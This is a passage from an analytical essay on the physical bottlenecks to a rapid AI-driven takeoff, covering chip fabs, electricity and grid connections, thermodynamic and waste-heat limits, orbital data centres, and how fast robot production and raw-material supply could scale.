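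Fab construction has a comparable idea, which Blaschitz calls virtual commissioning. Builders make a detailed computer model of the fab and use it to find faults before building the real one. AI could do this kind of work very well, and a large fab needs a lot of it because it has about 2,000 machines, each with around 50 connections to pipes, cables and other services. An error found in the model is easy to correct, but the same error in a finished clean room could hold up many other jobs.

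### Attempts to build faster

Several companies are trying to add leading-edge capacity quickly, relying mostly on human engineers and ordinary software. The most ambitious plan is Terafab, a joint venture between Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX that would make processors and memory and package them on one site in Grimes County, Texas. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that Terafab's $16.8 billion first phase was the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States in October 2026. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) puts the planned investment at $55 billion, with an option to go up to $119 billion.

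Terafab eventually aims to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, five times Dylan Patel's ceiling for the whole world in 2030. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*, Terafab staff have told equipment makers that, after 2032, they want to reach a million wafers a month. About 700,000 of those would be for memory, rivaling Samsung's estimated capacity for ordinary memory chips.

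Musk hopes to have a first working test chip from a separate research site in Austin in May or June 2027, and volume production in the second half of 2028. The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* reports that he put "big error bars" on these dates. His companies have missed many earlier targets and have never run a fab. Terafab's schedule allows about two years from the start of construction, compared with an average of two and a half years for American fabs in the 2010s. Samsung, which has built many fabs, was due to break ground on its first in Yongin, South Korea, in the same month as Terafab, and does not plan to start operating it until 2029.

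Intel joined the Terafab project in April, but the companies have not explained how they will work together, and Musk says Terafab will run the factory itself. Even if the building is ready on time, a new leading-edge manufacturer can need up to five years to reach good yields, according to L'Identità's *Terafab da 119 miliardi di dollari, la mega-fabbrica di chip*. AI could analyse the defects faster, but the trial batches would still take months.

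Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, is further along. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had EUV equipment running at its Hokkaido fab and had made a prototype on a 2-nanometre process. It had a 2027 deadline but no customer committed to buying in volume. A takeoff would probably bring in customers, since AI companies would want every usable chip, but it would not by itself raise the yield.

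If Terafab did reach volume production in 2028, it would suggest that much of the usual delay comes from caution and poor organisation, which AI could also reduce. But one company's success would not necessarily increase the world's chip production. L'Identità reports that Terafab is discussing buying up to 100 EUV machines between 2027 and 2030, with the first due by the middle of 2027. That is more than ASML plans to make in all of 2027. Musk has thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up their deliveries, and Terafab's buyers have asked Japanese toolmakers to deliver within months. As long as ASML can't make enough machines for everyone, each one that Terafab gets early probably makes another chipmaker wait longer.

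## Electricity as the next limit, and the physical limits behind it

Every chip needs electricity for as long as it runs. A software explosion on a fixed number of chips would need no extra power, because those chips are already running. Electricity matters more later in a takeoff, when factories might produce chips faster than anyone can build power plants for them.

### Power as a share of the cost

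As Shulman told Dwarkesh Patel, once chip technology stops improving, mass production can still make chips cheaper but cannot reduce the power each one uses, so electricity makes up a growing share of the cost of computing.

Dylan Patel says that doubling the price of power would raise the hourly cost of an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50. Power is therefore about ten cents of the $1.40, or 7%. If everything else became ten times cheaper, the hourly cost would fall only sixfold, to 23 cents, and power would be 43% of it. Patel also mentions a share of 10–15% for energy, which might reach 30% if AI companies switched to chips with lower profit margins than Nvidia's.

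Shulman's scenario deliberately leaves out improvements in chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware has been getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year. That is too slow to keep power demand from rising. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips still need about 1.8 times as much power each year, even with that efficiency gain.

As long as electricity is a small part of the total cost of computing, companies that have already paid for chips can afford several times the usual price for it. High prices are therefore unlikely to stop them. Delays are more serious, because a chip that sits unused for two years for lack of power loses much of its useful life.

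### Power supply in 2026

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. It forecasts about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of world electricity demand, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by data centres built for AI rose 50% in 2025, while world electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

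Epoch AI instead starts from chip sales, multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's maximum power, then by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The result is about 30 gigawatts for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State.

By Dylan Patel's count, more than 70% of AI data centres are in the United States, where the main obstacle is getting connected to the grid. Before a grid operator connects a new power plant or a large customer, it has to study how the connection would change the flow of power and what upgrades would be needed. The median wait for power plants has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, according to the magazine Works in Progress. TechTarget's *Power-constrained data architecture curbing AI ambitions* reports that expanding the transmission network in Northern Virginia,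 the country's largest data-centre market, can take eight years or more.

Texas shows how overloaded the grid connection process has become. In *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*, McEntush (2026) reports that large new customers waiting to connect to the state's main grid wanted 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 474 gigawatts by June 2026. The later figure is more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of it was for data centres. Much of this demand may never appear, because developers apply for several sites at once and often have no customer yet. The grid operator cannot tell which projects are real, and Texas has stopped issuing new permits.

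According to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026), 26% of the data centres due to open in 2025 were delayed, and the research firm Sightline Climate expected power constraints and shortages of grid equipment to delay 30–50% of those due in 2026.

Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power on site, usually from natural gas. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. But a site that relies on its own generators needs spares, so the IEA calculates that it has to build 30–70% more capacity than it uses. The agency expects on-site gas to supply 15–27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030. About a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building.

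Gas turbines are scarce too. Worldwide orders for them rose 70% in 2025. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of the most efficient type, expects to have at least 150 gigawatts of gas equipment under contract by the end of 2027. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* reports that this would effectively sell out its production through 2032. The company plans to have the capacity to make 30 gigawatts a year by 2030, for all its customers. Building a gas power plant now costs more than $3,000 per kilowatt, up from about $1,000 a decade ago, according to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*.

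### Will power run short before chips do?

Many analysts think power is already the tighter limit, or soon will be. The research firm Gartner has warned that 40% of data centres could face power constraints by 2027 (ITPro, *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*). The insurance broker Howden found that power demand from data centres is growing 19% a year, while the grid is growing only 2% (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*).

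The gap between those two rates matters less at first because data centres start from a small share of demand. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* puts it at roughly 5% of American electricity demand. Growth of 19% in that 5% would at first take up about 1% of the grid's supply a year, which is half of what the grid adds. If both rates continued, data centres would need more than all of the new supply after about five years. In a similar comparison, a teaching calculator from a Stanford course, energy is the bottleneck because the power available for AI is assumed to grow 15% a year and chip production 45%. But an input that grows slowly limits the total only once it is fully used, and the IEA's figure for growth in AI data centres' consumption in 2025 was more than three times the calculator's 15%.

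Dylan Patel thinks power is hard to expand, but much easier to expand than chip production, because there are many ways to generate it. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, but his firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment. Data centres can also run on converted aircraft engines, ship engines, truck-style piston engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Most of these are less efficient or cost more, but that hardly matters to somebody who already has the chips. He says that paying $3,500 per kilowatt for a plant, instead of $1,500, would add only a few cents to the hourly cost of a chip. That estimate holds for an H100, which needs about 1.75 kilowatts including its share of the data centre. The extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $3,500 per chip, or less than three cents an hour over 15 years of operation.

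The existing grid also has room for more data centres most of the time, because its builders sized it for the hottest days of the year. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down when demand peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. That cut equals switching off completely for 22 hours a year. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University study that puts the spare capacity at roughly 100 gigawatts.

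Workers may be harder to find. About 5,000 people were building OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, and at that rate 100 gigawatts would take about 400,000 workers. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel agrees that labour is a very serious constraint, and expects factories in Asia to ship large sections of data centres with the wiring and plumbing already in place.

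So far, the 2026 record favours his view that chips limit the total and power mostly affects where and when data centres open. If power were the tighter limit, finished chips would pile up and buyers would cut their orders. Instead, memory and advanced processor wafers have stayed scarce, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. (The high rents for old H100s fit either view, since a chip that is already installed has both silicon and power.)

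Some of Dylan Patel's other claims look less reliable. Early in 2026 he said developers in Texas could skip much of the red tape, but the state has since frozen permits. He also expects on-site plants to supply about half of the capacity added towards the end of the decade, and says data centres have ordered hundreds of gigawatts of equipment. Orders that large are hard to reconcile with the IEA's figure of 15–27 gigawatts by 2030, though some of the equipment may arrive after 2030 or never. The industry has found power for the perhaps 20–30 gigawatts of AI capacity it has been adding each year, but that is only weak evidence that it could find power for 200 gigawatts a year.

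### What 200 gigawatts a year would mean for the grid

Dylan Patel's ceiling for 2030, which he worked out from the number of EUV machines, is 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year. The following is a calculation, not a forecast. It compares that output with the electricity available:

- The 200 gigawatts covers only the servers. Cooling and losses add 20–30%, so each year's chips need about 250 gigawatts, and they run all the time.
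- American power plants generate about 500 gigawatts on average.
- The world generates about 3,700 gigawatts on average. Data centres use around 1.5% of its electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* (2026). If the IEA's 485 terawatt-hours is 1.5%, the total is about 32,000 terawatt-hours a year, which divided by 8,760 hours gives 3,700 gigawatts.

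One year's chips would therefore need half of America's electricity, or about 7% of the world's. Suppose that AI gets all the growth in generation and can also take up to a fifth of the electricity other users have today. The table shows how long it would take AI to use up that supply if every chip went to the United States, and if the chips were spread across the world.

| Yearly growth in generation | United States | World |
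|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 months | 4 years |
| 3% | 5 months | 5½ years |
| 5% | 5 months | No limit |
| 10% | 6 months | No limit |

If the world's electricity supply grew 5% a year, new power plants would at first supply less than the new chips needed. They would catch up before AI had taken a fifth of other users' electricity, because the growth compounds. World demand grew 3% in 2025, so growth would need to rise only modestly to reach that rate. No plausible growth rate in US supply would let the United States take all the new chips for even a year.

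If every chip were scrapped after five years, AI's demand for electricity would level off at 1,250 gigawatts, which the world could supply even at 3% growth. But while chips are scarce, owners have good reason to keep old ones running. The times in the table are too long, because the calculation leaves out the AI chips already in use before output reaches 200 gigawatts a year and holds output at that level, when it would probably keep rising.

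A takeoff limited by electricity would favour different countries from one limited by chips. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* reports that China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar power in 2025, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage. Wind and solar plants on average produce far less than their rated power, so China's additions might supply 70–90 gigawatts, about a third of what a year's chips would need in this calculation.

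### How far each kind of progress could go

If people and AI kept overcoming shortages of chips and power, effective compute would eventually reach physical limits. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how far it could grow before reaching them.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left | Running total |
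|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 | 13 |
| Better chip technology | about 6 | 19 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 24 |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | about 9 more | 33 |

Effective compute has recently grown by about one order of magnitude a year, so 24 orders would equal about 24 years of progress at that pace. Davidson and colleagues leave out regulation and other human constraints, and think progress could slow long before reaching these limits.

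Chip technology can be measured by how many calculations a chip can do per joule of energy, and chip production by how much energy all the chips use. Multiplying the two gives total computing power. In the long run, the limit on the number of chips is therefore a limit on energy.

The estimate for chip technology depends on Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. It says that erasing one bit of information must release a certain minimum of heat. Ordinary calculations erase information all the time. A chip that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8 can no longer tell whether it started with 3 and 5 or with 2 and 6. The minimum heat per bit is:

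E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

A calculation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and keeps one 8-bit result erases 8 bits, which Davidson and colleagues round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. A chip could then do at most 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude.

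Epoch AI thinks present chip designs could become about 200 times as efficient, which covers only about two of those orders of magnitude. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, that would take 16 years, and reaching Landauer's limit would take 44. Reversible computing might exceed that limit. It keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it erases nothing and the limit does not apply.

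Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. They also estimate that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, a gain of between five and six orders of magnitude. A 3,000-fold increase in today's electricity supply would bring it to about 11,000 terawatts, or 6% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, which accounts for the other nine orders of magnitude.

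Epoch AI's figure of 30 gigawatts for AI is about 0.8% of the world's average electricity generation, though actual use is usually lower because chips seldom all run at full power. From 0.8%, AI's share could grow only 12- to 37-fold before it reached the 10–30% that Davidson and colleagues allow.

### Why the software figure is so uncertain

No law like Landauer's gives a minimum amount of computing for learning something, so Davidson and colleagues compare AI training with a lifetime of human learning. Davidson and Houlden made the same comparison, with slightly different inputs, to get their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. In early 2025 Davidson and colleagues expected GPT-6 to take 10^29 calculations to train, five orders of magnitude more than a person needs. They add 4 to 12 orders for ways to improve on human learning, which gives a range of 9 to 17. The figure of 13 is the midpoint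 of that range.

The top of that range is 100 million times the bottom, and both parts of the estimate could change. Ostrovsky estimates that training recent leading models took around 10^26 calculations. If a model trained with that many calculations could match a person, the first part would be two orders of magnitude instead of five, and the range would be 6 to 14 orders of magnitude.

The late claim depends on how much software can improve. If it can improve by only six orders of magnitude, a fast software explosion could use up most of them within a few years, and chips and power would then limit the pace of progress. With 17 orders of magnitude, software could keep driving progress for much longer, provided researchers could keep finding the improvements.

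### Waste heat

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Shulman told Dwarkesh Patel that humanity uses less than a thousandth of the planet's "heat envelope". People use about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The planet has to warm to radiate extra heat. By a simple calculation, it would warm by about 1 °C if people released 100 times as much heat as they do today, and by about 10 °C if they released 1,000 times as much. These figures leave out greenhouse gases and feedbacks such as melting ice.

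Steady doubling would reach even this distant limit fairly soon. The power that AI data centres need has roughly doubled every year. If it grew from 30 gigawatts, seven more doublings would take it past the world's present electricity supply, and sixteen would take it to 2,000 terawatts, 100 times humanity's present energy use.

Energy sources differ greatly in how much heat they add to the planet. Nuclear reactors add heat that the planet would not otherwise receive, and so would satellites that beamed solar power to the ground. Solar panels on the ground add much less because they mostly collect sunlight that the surface would have absorbed anyway, though dark panels on pale sand absorb some that the sand would have reflected. The estimate for energy captured on Earth is based on solar power, so waste heat is less of a problem for it than for the same amount of nuclear power. AI could use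 the other nine orders of magnitude only away from the Earth.

### Data centres in orbit

Elon Musk wants to put AI chips on satellites much sooner than that. Solar power is almost free in orbit, and Musk argues that developers will not get permits for hundreds of gigawatts on the ground. A satellite also radiates its heat straight into space.

Getting rid of that heat is difficult but possible. An ideal flat panel at 60 °C radiates about 700 watts per square metre from each side, so a gigawatt of computers would need at least 0.7 square kilometres of radiator. The solar panels to power them would need several times that area. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that hotter chips would help, because radiation rises steeply with temperature. Dylan Patel replied that designers can pack more power into each square millimetre of a chip but cannot run it hotter. Packing in more power might give 20% more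 performance, but it takes elaborate liquid cooling, which is much harder to provide in space.

He has several other objections:

- **Repairs.** About 15% of newly installed Blackwell chips have to come out of their servers. Some only need plugging back in, but others go back to the manufacturer. Musk's answer is that chips rarely fail after an initial period, so operators could test them on the ground first.
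- **Delay.** Testing the chips, taking the system apart, launching it and starting it up again would take months. Six months is 10% of a five-year working life, and it comes when the chips are most valuable.
- **Communication.** Developers often spread a large model over many racks. Starlink satellites exchange data at about 100 gigabits a second. A data centre gives each chip several times that, and one of Nvidia's racks holds 72 chips. Networking already accounts for 15–20% of a cluster's cost, and laser links between satellites would cost more than the mass-produced ones on the ground.

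The savings would also be small at present, because power is a minor part of the cost and an orbital data centre needs the same scarce chips as one on the ground. Dylan Patel expects orbit to make sense eventually, but not this decade, once chips are plentiful and land and energy are the main limits. He thinks chip production might catch up with demand by about 2035.

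## Robots and raw materials as later limits

People build fabs, power plants and mines by hand and with machines they operate. If AI made thinking abundant, it could plan a site and find every mistake in the drawings, but people would still have to pour the concrete and pull the cables. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman supposed that hand motions are about 10% of the work people do today. If AI did the other 90%, the same hands could do ten times as much work, but any further increase would require more hands.

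Robots could supply them, but there are not many robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, expect nearly unlimited demand for a robot that could replace a manual worker at a fraction of the cost. But companies would have to build each robot to meet that demand, whereas they can run many copies of a good AI model the day they have it.

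Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for accelerating growth in physical production. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide it into three stages. At first, AI directs human workers. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, much smaller machines might take over, because small things are quicker to build, as bacteria show. Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough, and expect the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and move more slowly.

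### People directed by AI

In the first stage, AI would watch manual workers through cameras and microphones and advise each of them, much as in Shulman's example of the phone and headset. It would also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in output by multiplying three factors:

- **Better workers, about twofold.** Within a firm, the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one.
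- **Better-run firms, about threefold.** Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.
- **More manual workers, about twofold.** Office workers whose jobs AI has taken would move into physical work.

The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

The factors probably overlap. A well-run firm is productive partly because it hires and trains good people, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. The best firms also own better equipment, which Davidson and Hadshar concede AI could not improve as quickly. The new workers would need equipment too. In the Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.6 on labour, twice as many workers, each twice as good, produce only 2.3 times as much with the same machines, instead of four times, which lowers the total from 12 to about 7. Shulman gets a similar gain of five- to tenfold by imagining that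 workers everywhere became as productive as those in rich countries, though he says this ignores the delay in building tools for them.

Chip production would benefit mainly while fabs are being built, because finished fabs already run largely automatically. Workers might also object to being filmed all day. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that this kind of productivity gain could reduce people's freedom, and that its spread would depend partly on regulation and how quickly people adapted.

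### How quickly robots could double

Having AI direct human workers gives a one-time gain, because people can only work so efficiently. For growth to continue, robots have to make robots. Davidson and Hadshar picture sets of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, so that the whole set can reproduce itself even though no single robot builds its own copy. They estimate by two methods that such a system could at first double in about a year, using today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour to run it.

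The first estimate compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note mistakenly gives both figures in billions, but the ratio is the same.) If all that output were new buildings and equipment, manufacturing would replace itself in about two years. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and this calculation leaves out the cost of human labour. On the other hand, automated factories could run all night, and Davidson and Hadshar think excellent management would shorten the time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less.

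However, looking only at manufacturing makes growth seem faster than it would be, because a self-reproducing industry also needs mines, power plants and ports, which need more capital for every dollar they produce. Growing that fast would also require putting all the output into growth. If people used half of it for other things, such as houses and hospitals, a doubling time of one year would become two.

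The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. In Shulman's version, a $50,000 robot produces a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, so it would also pay for itself in months.

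But the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. For example, a $1 billion factory that makes 100,000 robots a year for ten years would add $1,000 to the cost of each robot. If the whole industry had to double within a year, that year's production would have to cover the full cost of a second factory, or $10,000 per robot. Shulman therefore multiplies capital costs by about ten.

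The same reasoning can be written as a formula. Let c be the cost of a robot when factories last ten years, v the value it produces in a year, and T the doubling time in years. If the whole cost is capital, it rises by a factor of 10/T when the industry has to double in T years. In that time the robot earns v × T. The two are equal when:

T = √(10c / v)

The table sets v at $240,000.

| Cost of a robot (c) | Simple payback time | Doubling time, including new factories |
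|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5 months | 2 years |
| $50,000 | 2½ months | 1.4 years |
| $5,000 | 8 days | 5½ months |

The first row matches the doubling time of one to two years that Davidson and Hadshar reach without a formula. They then suppose that half the cost of a robot is human thinking, which AI would supply for free, and conclude that the doubling time would halve. In the formula it falls by less than a third, because faster growth makes the factories more expensive. The last row is close to Shulman's case. He expects mass production, free thinking by AI and better designs to cut costs tenfold or more, which would offset the tenfold rise in capital costs and bring doubling times down to months. Whether doubling takes months or a year or two therefore depends mostly on how cheap robots become.

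An economist would also question the $240,000. Robots would earn that much while they were rare. A billion robots would compete with each other, and manual work would become cheap unless land, machines and materials had multiplied as well. Shulman accepts that the financial return would diverge from the speed of physical reproduction, and says the speed is what counts. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the first. They write "a few years" in the last line of their appendix, so the one-year estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

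They expect doublings to get faster with practice. In other industries, costs have typically halved after production doubled between one and ten times, and they guess one to five times for robots. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that costs fall 20% with each doubling, as they did for solar panels, so that they halve after about three. If the first three doublings took a year each and halving the cost halved the doubling time, the next three would take 18 months and the three after that nine months. With the formula above, the second three doublings would take just over two years. Both versions assume that anything that gets cheaper also gets quicker to build. That is often false, because some steps, such as the month concrete takes to harden, don't speed up as costs fall.

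### Turning car factories over to robots

Shulman proposes getting past the slow early doublings by converting an existing industry to make robots. The world's installations of industrial robots are worth $16.7 billion a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), while the car industry has revenue of over $2 trillion and makes more than 60 million cars a year. Shulman estimates that if the car industry produced the same mass of robots instead, it could make a billion human-sized ones a year. Todd repeats the calculation with newer figures of 90 million cars at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. If robots weigh 80 kilograms each and converted factories produce half their former tonnage, they could make about 840 million robots a year.

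Weight is a generous measure, though, because much of a car is pressed steel and glass. A billion robots at $50,000 each would cost $50 trillion, 25 times the car industry's present revenue. That revenue would cover a billion robots only if each cost about $2,000. Shulman grants that cars are worth somewhat less per kilogram than high-end robots, but for an 80-kilogram robot at $50,000 the difference is nearly thirtyfold. Some of that difference comes from the cost of engineers and small production runs, which would disappear. The rest comes from precision parts that car factories do not make.

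McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* identifies actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move a robot's joints, as the most important supply constraint. They make up 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, and their suppliers are among the least prepared for large volumes. Force and touch sensors have a similar problem. Batteries and computers are easier to supply because other industries already make them in bulk, and McKinsey notes that the supply chain for motors, magnets and bearings overlaps with the one for electric cars.

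A shortage of even one kind of gear could severely limit robot production. Humanoid.guide (2026), which sells market research on robots, says that a precision grinding machine makes only six to eight of the central parts for a harmonic drive, a compact gear used in robot joints, each day, with lead times of 14 months. If a robot had 14 such joints, one machine could supply about 180 robots a year, and a billion robots would take more than five million machines. Nobody would build robots that way, because designers could choose other gears or manufacturers could change how they make parts. The same source says that Figure AI, an American robot maker, cut the production time of its parts more than 30,000-fold by changing its methods. But redesigning a joint and proving that it lasts takes time.

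### A conversion under way

Tesla is carrying out a small version of Shulman's plan. Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Tesla closed the lines in Fremont, California, that made two of its car models, and moved workers and engineers to its humanoid robot, Optimus. In October it announced its first production-quality robots from the new lines. The switch from cars to robots took five months, though Tesla had already designed the robot and planned the lines.

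Producing robots in volume has been harder. Tesla's output rose about tenfold over the summer, to a few hundred robots a week, but the company has trouble making them reliably, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Shulman said in 2023 that hands would probably be the scarcest part. The Optimus hand and forearm have more than 100 screws and other small parts, and workers still fit many of them manually because the automatic equipment does not always line them up correctly. Some of the touch sensors have also failed. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has called Optimus the hardest product Tesla has ever tried to scale up, because everything in it is new and no supply chain for it existed.

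Many of these problems concern design and fault-finding, so a million good AI engineers could help with them. Musk aims to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That would be about a million a year, so making a billion a year would take roughly a thousand factories of that size, plus enough suppliers to support them.

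The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped across the industry in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint expects over 50,000 for the year, about three times as many as in 2025. Other counts differ, partly because companies disagree on whether a robot with wheels is a humanoid. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a rival firm's figure of 19,100 for the first half of the year, compared with Counterpoint's 22,000.

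Few of these robots make anything. In the first half of 2026, a third went into entertainment, 27% into research and data collection, and only about 13% into manufacturing, according to Counterpoint figures reported in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The rival firm says over 70% had industrial or commercial uses, but "commercial" can include greeting visitors. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis found that only about 10% of the robots made in 2025 were used for real-world work. According to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten.

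This record is a poor guide to what would happen if AI could suddenly control a robot as well as a person controls a body, because poor software is one reason demand is low. Shulman argues that companies make few robot hands partly because nobody can yet use them well. The record is more useful for showing where any scale-up in the next few years would start, with production of tens of thousands of humanoids a year and suppliers equipped for that volume.

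### The wartime comparison

The Second World War is the usual precedent for a fast conversion. American factories made about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. Output tripled in 1941 but grew only about 12% in 1944, though by then the planes were getting heavier. Making a different product took practice even for experienced manufacturers. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach its goal of a bomber an hour until 1944.

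Todd suggested that converted factories might make a billion robots a year within five years. A reader of *How quickly could robots scale up?* guessed, after a quick look at the data, that output of combat aircraft grew tenfold in the first year or two and then about doubled each year. The table shows how long it would take to go from 50,000 robots a year to a billion a year at different growth rates.

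| Growth in yearly output | Years to reach a billion a year |
|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 4.3 |
| Threefold every year, as from 2025 to 2026 | 9 |
| Tenfold in 18 months, then doubling every year | 12½ |
| Doubling every year | 14 |

Todd's five-year timeline therefore requires the fastest phase of the wartime expansion to continue for more than four years. Shulman would reply that wartime managers had no superhuman help, and that AI could understand every part of the process and direct every worker. With such help, Willow Run might have reached full production much sooner. It is less clear that the machine tools and aluminium would have been produced sooner, and robots depend similarly on actuators and magnets.

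Building new factories might not be the slowest step. Davidson and Hadshar say a factory usually takes one to two years to build, and cite Tesla's car plant in Shanghai as proof that a determined company can build one in less than a year. A robot factory doesn't need clean rooms like a fab's, but it does need equipment, and the companies that make that equipment would also be trying to double their output.

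### What living things show

Many living things multiply much faster than any industry grows. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, and the quickest cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in a day. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Because flies and rats have brains and can respond to their surroundings, Davidson and Hadshar use them to argue that machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

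This is good evidence that physics allows such speeds, but poor evidence about robots made of steel and silicon. An animal builds itself from a few kinds of molecule that its food already contains, whereas an industrial economy has to make thousands of materials, many at high temperatures or great purity. Fruit flies cannot build chips, and designing a fly-sized machine that could would be a much harder problem than robotics. Shulman, who uses the same examples, adds that fast growth depends on ideal conditions, and that a brain grown from cells has no port for loading a trained AI. He prefers not to rest his argument on such technology. The comparison could also understate the possible speed, because natural selection does not specifically favor the fastest possible design.

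Davidson and Hadshar also extend their cost curves until there are as many robots as sunlight on Earth could power, about a billion times as many as people had built by 2025. Their cautious version gives a doubling time of a few days, their middle one a few hours, and their aggressive one less than a second. Nothing that has to move materials around could double in less than a second, which suggests that none of the three versions is very reliable at that scale.

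### Raw materials

Different products of an industrial explosion would need different materials. Chips contain very little material, but it has to be extremely pure, as do the gases and chemicals that fabs use. Shortages of these materials usually come from too few refiners, not too little ore. Power grids and data centres need large amounts of copper and aluminium, and special steel for transformer cores. Robots need lithium for batteries and rare-earth metals such as neodymium for the strong magnets in their motors. China refines most of the world's rare earths and has restricted exports of some of them.

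For a billion robots a year, magnets look like a tighter limit than batteries. If each robot had a two-kilowatt-hour battery, the 60-kilowatt-hour battery of an ordinary electric car would be enough for 30 robots, so converting car production would free a large supply. But ETV Bharat reports that Tesla says batteries still limit how fast it can increase vehicle production, and that it is expanding its lithium refining in Texas. At two kilograms of magnets per robot, a billion robots would need two million tonnes a year, and the world makes only a few hundred thousand.

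A new mine commonly takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. Most of that time passes before construction starts, while the company drills test holes, studies the deposit, applies for permits and raises money. AI could speed up the studies and applications, and companies that needed more material quickly would first expand their existing mines. But they would still have to drill to reach the ore at a new site, and local people may oppose a mine however quickly it could be planned.

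Davidson and Hadshar doubt that materials would stop an industrial explosion, since people have always found ways round shortages. The human body also shows that something with a person's abilities can be made mainly of carbon, oxygen and other abundant elements. But Davidson and Hadshar accept that materials could be a bottleneck along the way.

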